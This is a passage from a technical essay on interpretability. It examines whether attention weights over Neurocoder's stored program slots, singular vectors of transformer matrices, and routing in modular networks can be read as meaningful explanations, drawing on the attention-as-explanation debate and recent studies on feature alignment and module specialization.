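Neurocoder improved results on many other tasks. In two Atari games where the original agent scored almost nothing after 300 million training steps, the agent with Neurocoder scored 1,500 to 3,000. These scores show that the design helps, but they don't show that the network has divided the game into parts, although Le and Venkatesh say the result confirms the importance of breaking a complex solution into simple stored programs.

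In another experiment, the network had to run sequences of four algorithms: copying, repeated copying, associative recall and sorting by priority. After training on sequences of four tasks, only the Neurocoder model performed well on sequences of eight. The true sub-tasks are known here and a label marks each one, so it would have been easy to check whether each algorithm had its own slots. Le and Venkatesh report error rates for this task but no attention map.

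Their ablations all test design choices: the number of heads, reading steps and slots; the least-used rule; the orthogonality penalty; and the residual program $R$. They report no probing and no experiment that removes a single slot from a trained network. The ablations can therefore show that the design needs a certain feature, but not that a particular slot does a particular job.

The results for $R$ show how much an attention map can leave out. Le and Venkatesh trained Neurocoder with DenseNet, another deep image classifier, and measured its accuracy in percent:

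| Data and heads per step | Without $R$ | With $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $H = 1$ | 77.4 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $H = 3$ | 80.8 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100, $H = 1$ | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100, $H = 3$ | 75.0 | 79.3 |

DenseNet without Neurocoder reaches 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 78.1% on CIFAR-100. Neurocoder improves on these scores only when it includes $R$, the one matrix that attention does not assemble.

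The figures don't fit very well with the idea that $R$ makes up for the low rank of the active program. With three heads and five steps, the active program has 15 components. That is enough for CIFAR-10, where a layer with 10 outputs has a rank of at most 10, but far too few for CIFAR-100, which has 100 outputs. If the idea were right, $R$ should help more on CIFAR-100, but it adds 4.3 points there and 14.8 on CIFAR-10. Something other than rank probably limits the active program on CIFAR-10, perhaps the overlap between its components.

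The figures compare networks trained separately, so they do not show what each matrix contributes in a network that has both. This does not affect the published attention patterns, because the three models they come from have no $R$. But it means the same kind of map might not explain Neurocoder's best photograph classifiers.

### A large weight can make a small contribution

Even a complete map of attention to $M_U$ would not show how much each slot contributes to a component. The contribution also depends on the slot's response to the input, $r_i = x \cdot M_U(i)$. The input's match with the retrieved vector $u_n$ is

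$$x \cdot u_n = \sum_i w_{i,n}\, r_i$$

Suppose one slot has a weight of 0.9 and a response of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a response of 5. The first contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the second contributes $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. A heatmap of the weights would make the first look nine times as important, although the second contributes more than five times as much.

In Neurocoder, the largest content weight in a table is at most 7.4 times the smallest. Responses have no such limit and can be close to zero, very large or negative, so they may well affect the contributions more than the weights do.

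A large contribution can also leave the decision unchanged. If a component adds 0.5 to the scores of both class A and class B, the network's choice between them stays the same. A component that adds only 0.09 to class A's score could change a close decision.

Different weights can also give the same result. Suppose three slots respond to an image with 2, 4 and 6. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give

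$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 6 = 4$$

and the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 4. The first heatmap would highlight the middle slot and the second would highlight the other two, but if everything else stays the same, the output for this image is identical. With ten slots, the weights can vary in eight independent ways without changing either their sum or the result.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

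Researchers argued over the same problems in 2019 for attention over words. The networks computed a hidden state for each word in a text and combined the states using attention weights. Many researchers had treated the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the network's decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption in two ways. First, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word (the gradient), and how much the output changes when the word is removed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.4 for short movie reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey or baseball.

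Then they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative movie review, the original attention highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found quite different weights, highlighting "was" instead, that gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the data sets, they often found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. An exception was a network that recognised diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

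Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights show which hidden states matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Networks that attend to whole sentences predicted the same class in 84% to 90% of test documents both when the highest-weighted sentence was removed and when a random one was. When only one of the two removals changed the class, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights did carry some information.

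They also removed items one by one until the class changed. Ordering the removals by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually required fewer removals than ordering them by the weights themselves. Ordering them by the product of gradient and weight often required slightly fewer still. This product resembles the contribution in the numerical example above, where a slot's weight matters only in combination with its response.

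Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained network would produce them. A network that combines 179 words into one score can reach the same score in many ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

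They proposed four tests:

- **Even weights:** They trained networks with equal weights on all words. On two news data sets these did almost as well as networks with learned attention (for example, 0.960 against 0.964 on a combined measure of precision and recall). Attention can't explain much about a task that doesn't need it.
- **Repeated training:** They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For some texts it varied a lot, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found less remarkable.
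- **Transfer:** They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On long movie reviews it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with even weights.
- **A trained rival:** They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible. It succeeded on all four data sets they tried, but the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. The rival's weights also usually did badly in the transfer test.

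The transfer results show that learned attention is not arbitrary. The rivals show that different attention can produce the same predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation. They argue that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible.

Later work did not settle the matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers should use attention to find the important words when saliency methods exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that it could not serve as an explanation. But that result is about users, and a description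 of a model may be faithful without increasing their trust.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, but notes that they can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong data. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate is unlikely to end soon. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend forming hypotheses from attention maps and testing them with interventions. This approach is sensible for stored components too.

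### From words to stored components

One of the main objections to attention over words is weaker for slots. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at the word "waste" also contains information from the words around it, so a large weight on that state need not mean that "waste" itself mattered. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from about 0.4 to 0.69 for the short movie reviews. Serrano and Smith found attention about as good as gradients, or better, in networks without this mixing. Neurocoder's slots do not mix with one another before the network reads them, and their contents are fixed after training, so they resemble the words in those networks.

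The arguments about contribution and alternative weights do apply to Neurocoder, because it also forms weighted sums, and so does the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter. The two sets of weights in the three-slot example give the same result for one image, but they would usually give different results for an image with different responses. Showing that the whole network can be read differently would require a controller that produces different weights and still gives the right outputs across many images.

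The even-weights test is easy to apply by fixing the attention to all slots at the same value, retraining, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Comparing attention maps across repeated training runs is harder. The third word of a review is the same in every run, but slot 3 can hold something different each time, so one first has to match the slots by their contents or effects. The transfer test has the same difficulty, because another network can use weights on words but cannot use weights on a different network's slots.

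A slot holds a list of numbers, so a reader has to find out both what it does and whether it affected the decision. With an input word such as "waste", the reader already knows the meaning and only has to find out whether the word affected the decision. Saliency methods for input words identify which parts of the input matter, so they do not show what a slot does.

### Twelve weights that could be read

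Routing weights can be informative when there are few of them and they connect things whose meaning is already known. The network in *Block-Operations* (Dietz and Klakow, 2024) divides its internal state into blocks and uses softmax weights to copy or average them. These weights route data, not stored sub-programs, so they are closer to attention over words than to Neurocoder's attention over slots.

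In one of their tasks, the network receives two pairs of digits and must add the pair that a label selects, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Training covered every combination for the first pair but only some for the second. Ordinary feedforward networks got every unseen combination wrong. Networks with block routing got them all right in 25 of 240 runs.

Dietz and Klakow inspected one small network that did well on the unseen combinations. It had 12 routing weights and three gates that select between copying a block and computing a new one. Each digit of the relevant pair had a weight of 0.5, and those of the irrelevant pair had a weight of 0.

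The network was therefore averaging the two relevant digits into a single block. This works because each digit is a list of ten numbers with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. The average of a 3 and an 8 has 0.5 in the positions for 3 and 8, so it keeps both digits and loses only their order, which doesn't affect the sum. Dietz and Klakow note that a person would intuitively move each digit separately, and they consider the network's solution more efficient.

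A weight of 0 is also easier to interpret than a small weight, because it cancels the contribution no matter how strong the response is. Neurocoder's content weights can never reach 0, and its multi-step digit classifier with 10 slots has 150 weights for each image across its five components and three tables.

The 12 weights show which digits the network selects, but not how it adds them. They do not prove that the network ignores the other pair, because the part that computes new blocks also receives the original digits directly. Dietz and Klakow found that several gates moved towards copying during training, which makes this direct route less important, but they do not report blocking it to see whether the answers stay the same.

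## Whether singular vectors are meaningful units

Unlike the digits in the block-routing network, Neurocoder's stored vectors have no meaning that a reader already knows. Le and Venkatesh modelled these vectors on singular vectors, so the case for reading them as parts of a task would be stronger if singular vectors tended to match such parts. Recent evidence from language and image models suggests that some do, but it comes from ordinary matrices that stay fixed after training.

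### Reasons for doubt

The singular value decomposition first finds the input direction that a matrix stretches most, then the most stretched direction at right angles to it, and so on. The calculation uses no information about the task.

The sign of each pair of singular vectors $(u, v)$ is arbitrary because $\sigma u v^\top = \sigma (-u)(-v)^\top$, so software may return either version. But opposite directions can have different meanings. If $u$ points towards names and away from verbs, the label "names" fits $u$ and "verbs" fits $-u$.

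If two singular values are equal, the directions are arbitrary as well. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

One version splits the matrix along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the other along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Both are valid decompositions, and rotating the directions by any other angle gives another valid one.

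Exact ties are rare in trained matrices, but near ties cause similar trouble. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.99 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, so they do almost the same thing to every input. Both have singular values of 2.01 and 1.99, but the singular vectors of the left matrix lie along the axes, while those of the right matrix lie at 45 degrees to them.

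The method also imposes right angles whether or not the parts of the task have them. Take two overlapping patterns, $p = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, and build a matrix that responds to each pattern by reproducing it:

$$W = pp^\top + qq^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, with directions of about $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$. The stronger direction lies halfway between $p$ and $q$, and the weaker one lies along their difference, so the decomposition recovers neither original pattern.

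### A toy model in which singular vectors match features

Several groups have nevertheless found singular vectors in language models that seem to match meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates why this happens.

The models are transformers, which hold a vector for each token and use components called attention heads to move information between tokens. To decide how much one token should take from another, a head compares their vectors $r$ and $s$ through a learned matrix $\Omega$. The score is

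$$\ell = r^\top \Omega s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (r \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot s)$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the singular vectors of $\Omega$. A softmax over the scores for all the available tokens then gives the attention weights. Term $k$ is large and positive when $r$ matches $u_k$ and $s$ matches $v_k$, or when both match the opposite directions.

Franco and colleagues assume that a token's vector is a sum of features, which are directions that each represent some property, such as "this word is a name". In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so they built a toy model in which they could observe them. Each token has a random selection of features at random strengths. They trained the model to recover these strengths from the token's vector, and a single attention head to respond to particular pairs of features. The model learns the feature directions and the head's matrix together.

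The smaller run had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without the attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added a head that had to respond when one token had feature 0 and the other had feature 1. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value, with $u$ matching feature 0 and $v$ matching feature 1. These two features had also become orthogonal to all the others, which shared the remaining dimensions.

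The larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions. The head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, with target scores falling steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target scores. The result also held across different random seeds, head sizes and numbers of features.

A run with four pairs shows how the alignment develops. The singular vector for the strongest pair reached its final position around training step 1,500. The next one kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then the corresponding feature turned abruptly to a right angle with the first. Overlapping features are harder to recover from a token's vector, so training pushes the important ones apart. In this model, the features themselves become orthogonal, so the orthogonal singular vectors reflect how the features are arranged.

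The target scores in this design always differed from pair to pair, which kept the singular values distinct. If two pairs of orthogonal features had equal scores, the decomposition could mix them at any angle, as in the 2-by-2 example. When the head had to respond to more pairs than it had dimensions, the stronger pairs still had one singular vector each, but the weakest pairs shared the last one, so the head could confuse them.

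### The alignment theorem

Franco and colleagues proved a result for the simplest case. The features are fixed, and the head has to respond to one pair: feature $x_1$ in one token and feature $y_1$ in the other. At the minimum of the training loss, $\Omega$ has only one nonzero singular value, and its singular vectors are

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1, \qquad \text{where } \Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

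and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum for the features $y_i$. The matrix $\Sigma_X$ records how the features are spread through the space. In their model it is proportional to the covariance of the tokens' vectors. Multiplying by its inverse is a form of whitening, which plays down directions that many features share.

The overlapping patterns $p$ and $q$ show what this does. Suppose they are the only two features and the head has to find $p$. Then $\Sigma_X$ is the matrix $W$ from the earlier example, and

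$$\Sigma_X^{-1} p = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

This vector points along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is 37 degrees away from $p$ and at a right angle to $q$. The head can therefore respond to $p$ without responding to $q$. In general, the theorem gives the direction that best detects a feature, and this is the feature's own direction only in special cases.

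One such case is isotropic features, which are spread equally in all directions. Then $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity matrix, whitening changes only the length of a vector, and the match is exact. The ten pairs of opposite directions in the toy model are isotropic.

The proof covers less than the toy runs. It replaces the rule "respond only if both features are present" with the matrix that best approximates the rule by least squares, and shows that this matrix is the only minimum of the loss. Because the matrix has just one pair of singular vectors, the theorem does not explain how 20 feature pairs come to have separate singular vectors. Franco and colleagues rely on the toy runs for that, along with a separate proof that, in a small case, a penalty on overlap pushes the next feature to a right angle with a pair that has already aligned.

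A further theorem allows for features that are nearly isotropic. Write $a$ and $b$ for the relative departures of $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ from a multiple of the identity. The angle $\theta$ between a feature and its singular vector then satisfies

$$\sin\theta < \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}, \qquad \tau = 4ab + 2a + 2b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05, the angle is below 16 degrees. Once both exceed about 0.11, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Franco and colleagues estimated this departure for the language model GPT-2, using a large dictionary of directions that other researchers had extracted from it. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 55, so the guarantee does not extend to GPT-2.

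They argue that alignment can survive anyway. In another version of the toy model, they froze the features, stretched them along a random direction until they were about as uneven as in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine between features and their closest singular vectors was still above 0.75. But this version had only ten dimensions, where even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten orthogonal vectors, so the margin over chance is modest. Undoing the whitening improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts.

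### Sparse attention in GPT-2 and Pythia

We don't know the features of a real model, so we can't check directly whether the singular vectors match them. But we can test a consequence: if they match, and a head attends to a token because of one or two features, only one or two terms in the sum over $k$ should be large. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition. They apply it to the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

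Franco and colleagues used test sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, as in "Simon and Andrew were at work, and Simon gave a ball to". The model should continue with "Andrew". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 and a small Pythia model use for this task, called indirect object identification. Pythia's developers published snapshots from throughout its training, so Franco and colleagues could follow 12 of its heads over time.

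The decompositions became much sparser during training. By the end, one to four of the 64 singular vectors in each Pythia head were typically enough to account for the attention score. The number was also small for most of the GPT-2 heads examined.

This count can make a decomposition look sparser than it is. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total score, and terms can cancel. If the terms are 3, 2, 2, −2, −2 and −2, the total is 1, so the first term alone is enough, although all six have a similar size. The other measure that Franco and colleagues use doesn't have this problem:

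$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i^2}$$

where the $c_i$ are the $n$ terms. It equals 1 when all the terms have the same size and $1/n$ when only one differs from zero. For the six terms above it is 0.97, which correctly indicates that the decomposition is not sparse. In Pythia, $S$ also fell during training.

The most convincing evidence is a control for the rotation problem. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated each head's singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, $S$ no longer fell. The largest terms also often came from the smallest singular values, so a few dominant directions in the matrix cannot explain the sparsity. The singular vectors of these heads are therefore not interchangeable with arbitrary orthogonal directions.

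But we cannot tell from sparsity what a direction represents, and some heads did not become very sparse. Franco and colleagues also note that some singular vectors may just match directions that many features share. The Pythia results come from a single sentence and from heads already known to matter for it.

### Masks over singular directions

Another approach is to find out which singular directions a model needs for a task. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed the attention heads of GPT-2 Small and its MLP layers, the ordinary feedforward layers between attention layers. They gave every singular direction a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and trained only these values, with the loss

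$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y \mid x)\,\right] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first part is the KL divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$ and is zero when they are identical. The second part penalises large mask values, so a direction keeps a high mask value only if removing it would move the predictions away from $p$.

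A direction with a low mask value can still be active. A low value weakens directions in the matrices that compare tokens, but directions in the other matrices keep working and receive their input from an altered prompt, for example one with a name changed so that the right answer is different. These directions can still contribute whatever the altered prompt shares with the original, such as its grammar.

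Ahmad and colleagues tested two other tasks besides the one with two names. In one, the model chooses "he" or "she" for a named person. In the other, it completes the second year in a phrase such as "from 1314 to 13", which must be later than the first.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% (79%) |
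| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% (77%) |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | Not reported |

The masks are very sparse, though on the year task the masked model gave an exact match only a third of the time. Exact match is a strict measure for this task because many years are correct. Most of the other directions still process the altered prompt, so the result means that a few directions carry most of the information that distinguishes the two prompts, not that GPT-2 could run on 3% of its singular directions.

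Ahmad and colleagues say that the learned masks beat both randomly selected directions and those with the largest singular values, but their tables don't include this comparison. A better control would be to train masks over randomly rotated directions. If those masks were equally sparse, singular vectors would have no special role in the result.

They then examined what individual directions do. One attention head, which earlier work had described as copying names, has a direction that separates names from actions, another that responds strongly to names, and a third that responds to the first token of any text. This suggests that whole heads are too coarse a unit of analysis.

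The masks can also expose a misleading label. One direction in the last layer points towards "her", "hers" and "herself", and its singular value is more than twice that of any other pronoun direction listed. Yet its mask value fell to nearly zero. Its average activation is 0.755 when the right answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she", so it does almost nothing to distinguish the two, even though the label correctly describes what it writes.

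To test the pronoun directions that did matter, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". When they also doubled the strength of the change, the figures rose to 100% and 67%. The directions therefore influence the choice of pronoun, but at normal strength the replacement rarely changes "she" to "he". Larger multipliers flip nearly all predictions, but they push the scores far outside their normal range.

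Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some directions remain hard to interpret and that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match interpretable subroutines. The theorem by Franco and colleagues later provided a partial justification for the matrices that compare tokens, but it does not cover MLP layers or the matrices that determine what a head writes.

### Automatic labels for directions

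The model CLIP places images and captions in one shared space, so the direction of an image feature can be compared with the directions of words. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) used this in *From Weights to Concepts* to label singular vectors without running the model on any images. They took the matrices that determine what CLIP's attention heads output and expressed each output singular vector as a sum of a few concepts from a large public dictionary.

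Some of the results are coherent. The top direction of one head combines "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another combines "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos", and so seems to concern pairs. But some of this coherence comes from the method, which favours concepts that resemble those already chosen. Even with 50 concepts, no method Gentile and colleagues tried could fully reconstruct every vector, and they suggest that some vectors also contain noise or information that words don't capture.

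Their edits provide better evidence than the lists do. One data set shows birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to find directions whose labels concerned backgrounds, and set the singular values of those directions to zero. They compared this with removing the same number of singular values at random, and with an earlier method, TextSpan, which labels and removes whole heads:

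| Edit to CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Here the labels correctly predicted the effect of changing the network, which is evidence that they are faithful, not just plausible. However, removing whole heads gives most of the same improvement, and the finer units add only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 on the worst group.

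Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening relevant directions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three sets of photographs. When Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP return safe images in response to unsafe text, the success rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

Directions in language models aren't already linked to words, so interpreting them requires a different method. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the top three singular vectors from the attention matrices of Llama 3.2-1B, which has 512 heads. They treated the two signs of each vector as separate features. A language model read the 16 passages that most activated each feature and wrote an explanation of it. They then tested how well the explanation distinguished 8 other activating passages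 from 20 random ones.

In one head, a direction was labeled "festivals" and its partner "months holidays and seasonal events". Their scores were 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. When Cho and colleagues set the shared singular value to zero, this disrupted the head's attention between words such as "pumpkin" and "Halloween", as the labels suggest it would. Another pair of directions in the same head concerned places.

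Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest these may have more abstract functions that the method cannot describe. They also warn against treating the high scores as proof of meaning, since earlier studies found that the same kind of method gives plausible explanations for random features. Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline. A fairer one would be to run the whole procedure on random directions in the same model.

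One way to avoid the rotation problem is to compare whole subspaces instead of individual vectors. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) do this in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* for the 64-dimensional subspaces that GPT-2's heads read from and write to. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 64 and doesn't change when the directions within a subspace are rotated. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would score about 5.3 on average. The measure showed known connections between the heads in the two-name task more clearly than an older score that gives more weight to large singular values. A group of directions may therefore be a meaningful unit even where its individual singular vectors are not.

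### What would have to hold for stored vectors

These results all concern singular vectors computed from a finished matrix. Neurocoder instead builds a new matrix for each input from blended vectors, which are not that matrix's singular vectors. The alignment theorem would support a reading of the slots only if several further conditions held.

To be singular vectors, the retrieved vectors would have to be orthonormal. This requires every read to select a single slot, different reads to select different slots, and the stored vectors to be orthonormal. Neurocoder's softmax prevents a read from selecting a single slot, and its training only encourages orthogonality through a penalty. Even if the penalty made the stored vectors exactly orthogonal, that would not be evidence that the parts of the task are orthogonal.

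Many different inputs would also have to share one matrix. The proof by Franco and colleagues depends on this, because a matrix has a unique best value only if its inputs vary in every direction. In the earlier worked example, Neurocoder turned the input $(2, 1)$ into the output $(2.77, 1.93)$. The matrix

$$\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2.77 & 1.93 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.11 & 0.77 \\ 0.55 & 0.39 \end{pmatrix}$$

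gives the same output for this input, but its only input direction with nonzero strength is the input itself. If each matrix processes just one input, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the singular vectors of one such matrix to those of another. The digit classifier has 200 inputs, so at least 200 linearly independent images would have to share an active program before the data could determine it fully. The slots and the controller do link the programs for different images, but the theorem does not cover that kind of link.

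The input features would need to be close to isotropic, or else free to move apart during training. In the toy model, the features became orthogonal because training could change them. The digit classifier receives its images through a fixed random projection, so training can't change its input features. The theorem would then predict whitened detectors, which may point well away from the features.

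Finally, the true singular values would have to be well separated. In a task with ten equally important digits, several could be close together, and small changes in the matrix would then rotate the singular vectors. Checking Neurocoder's $\sigma_n$ would not rule this out, because they are not the singular values of the active program.

One could still test the active programs the way Franco and colleagues tested attention heads. One would decompose the finished matrix for each image, then check whether images of the same digit share their leading directions and whether the class scores are sparser in those directions than in randomly rotated ones. A positive result would be evidence that the active programs have meaningful parts, but it would not show that those parts are the slots, because different slots and attention weights can produce the same program.

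## Whether modules specialise when the true sub-tasks are known

Nobody can list the true parts of digit recognition, so a map of Neurocoder's attention can't be checked against them. Some researchers therefore generate data from separate rules and record which rule produced each example. They can then measure how closely a trained network's modules match the rules.

### Rules chosen by the experimenters

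Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built such data from $R$ equally common rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names the rule. The right answer is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

where each rule has its own fixed pair of coefficients. Other versions suit attention networks (the rule determines which tokens to look up and how to combine their contents) and recurrent networks (the rule determines how to update a running state). Some networks had to predict $y$ and others only its sign.

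Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of network:

| Model | What sets the routing weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: one large network receives $x$ and $c$ |
| Modular | Each module computes its own score from $x$ and $c$ |
| Modular-op | A separate function computes them from $c$ alone |
| GT-Modular | The experimenters fix them, so that each rule has its own module |

"GT" stands for ground truth, and this model serves as an oracle. The three modular designs have as many modules as there are rules, and each design outputs a weighted sum of its modules' outputs. Given enough capacity, each model in the table can imitate the one below it, so they can all represent the oracle's solution. If a large enough network fails to specialize, the cause is its training rather than a limit on what the design can represent.

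They trained about 20,000 networks of five sizes on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. For each setting, they drew five sets of rules and trained from five random starting points. Every training step used fresh examples, so overfitting can't explain the results.

### Scoring a table of routing weights

Let $A_{rm}$ be the average routing weight of module $m$ on examples of rule $r$. Suppose a network with three rules and three modules has

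$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Module 1 dominates on rules 1 and 2, module 3 dominates on rule 3, and module 2 has little to do. One measure of this collapse looks at the least-used module:

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

Here $p(m)$ is the average weight of module $m$ over all examples. It is $0.4/3 \approx 0.13$ for module 2, so $C_W = 0.6$. $C_W$ is 0 when all modules get equal weight and 1 when some module never gets any weight. A companion metric measures underuse across all the modules.

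The alignment score compares $A$ with the nearest perfect assignment, a permutation matrix $P$ with a single 1 in each row and column:

$$S_{align} = \min_P d(A, P)$$

Mittal and colleagues take $d$ to be a normalized sum of the absolute differences between entries. One way to normalize is to divide by $2R$, the largest possible sum. Of the six possible assignments, the closest to $A$ gives each rule the module with the same number. The three rows then differ from $P$ by 0.4, 1.6 and 0.4, for a total of 2.4 and a score of $2.4/6 = 0.4$. The next best assignment swaps modules 1 and 2 and scores 0.47.

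Inverse mutual information measures how little the choice of module reveals about the rule:

$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R} \sum_{m,r} p(m,r) \log \frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

The measure is 0 if the module identifies the rule exactly and 1 if it gives no information. For $A$ it is 0.75, so the routing provides only a quarter of the information needed to identify the rule, even though two of the three rows have a weight of 0.8, which would look decisive on a heatmap.

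The last measure, adaptation, checks whether the use of the modules follows changes in how common the rules are:

$$S_A = \mathbb{E}_p \left[ \sum_i \left| p(\hat r_i) - q(\hat m_i) \right| \right]$$

The measure sorts the rule frequencies $p$ and the module usages $q$ by size, then adds up the absolute differences between them. If the three rules have frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the modules in the example get 0.70, 0.13 and 0.17 of the weight, and the differences after sorting add up to $0.10 + 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.26$. The measure averages this sum over many random frequencies. Sorting can pair a rule with the wrong module. Here it pairs rule 3 with module 2, although module 3 has most of the weight on that rule.

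Lower is better on every measure, and some simple cases help to interpret them:

| Routing with three rules | Collapse, $C_W$ | Alignment | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate module for each rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The matrix $A$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Even weights on every example | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One module for everything | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Alignment and mutual information each take the same value under even blending as under total collapse, so a separate collapse measure is necessary. With this normalization, the alignment score for even weights is $1 - 1/R$ for $R$ rules, which is 0.5 for 2 rules and 0.97 for 32, so a score means little without the random baseline for the same number of rules.

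All these measures use only the routing weights. We can infer what a module computes from these weights only if that module supplies the entire output and the answers are right.

### Trained routing against the oracle

Mittal and colleagues found that ordinary training produced better specialization than random routing but remained far from the oracle on all three specialization measures. The gap widened and collapse worsened as they added rules. Random routing does not cause collapse because it uses every module equally.

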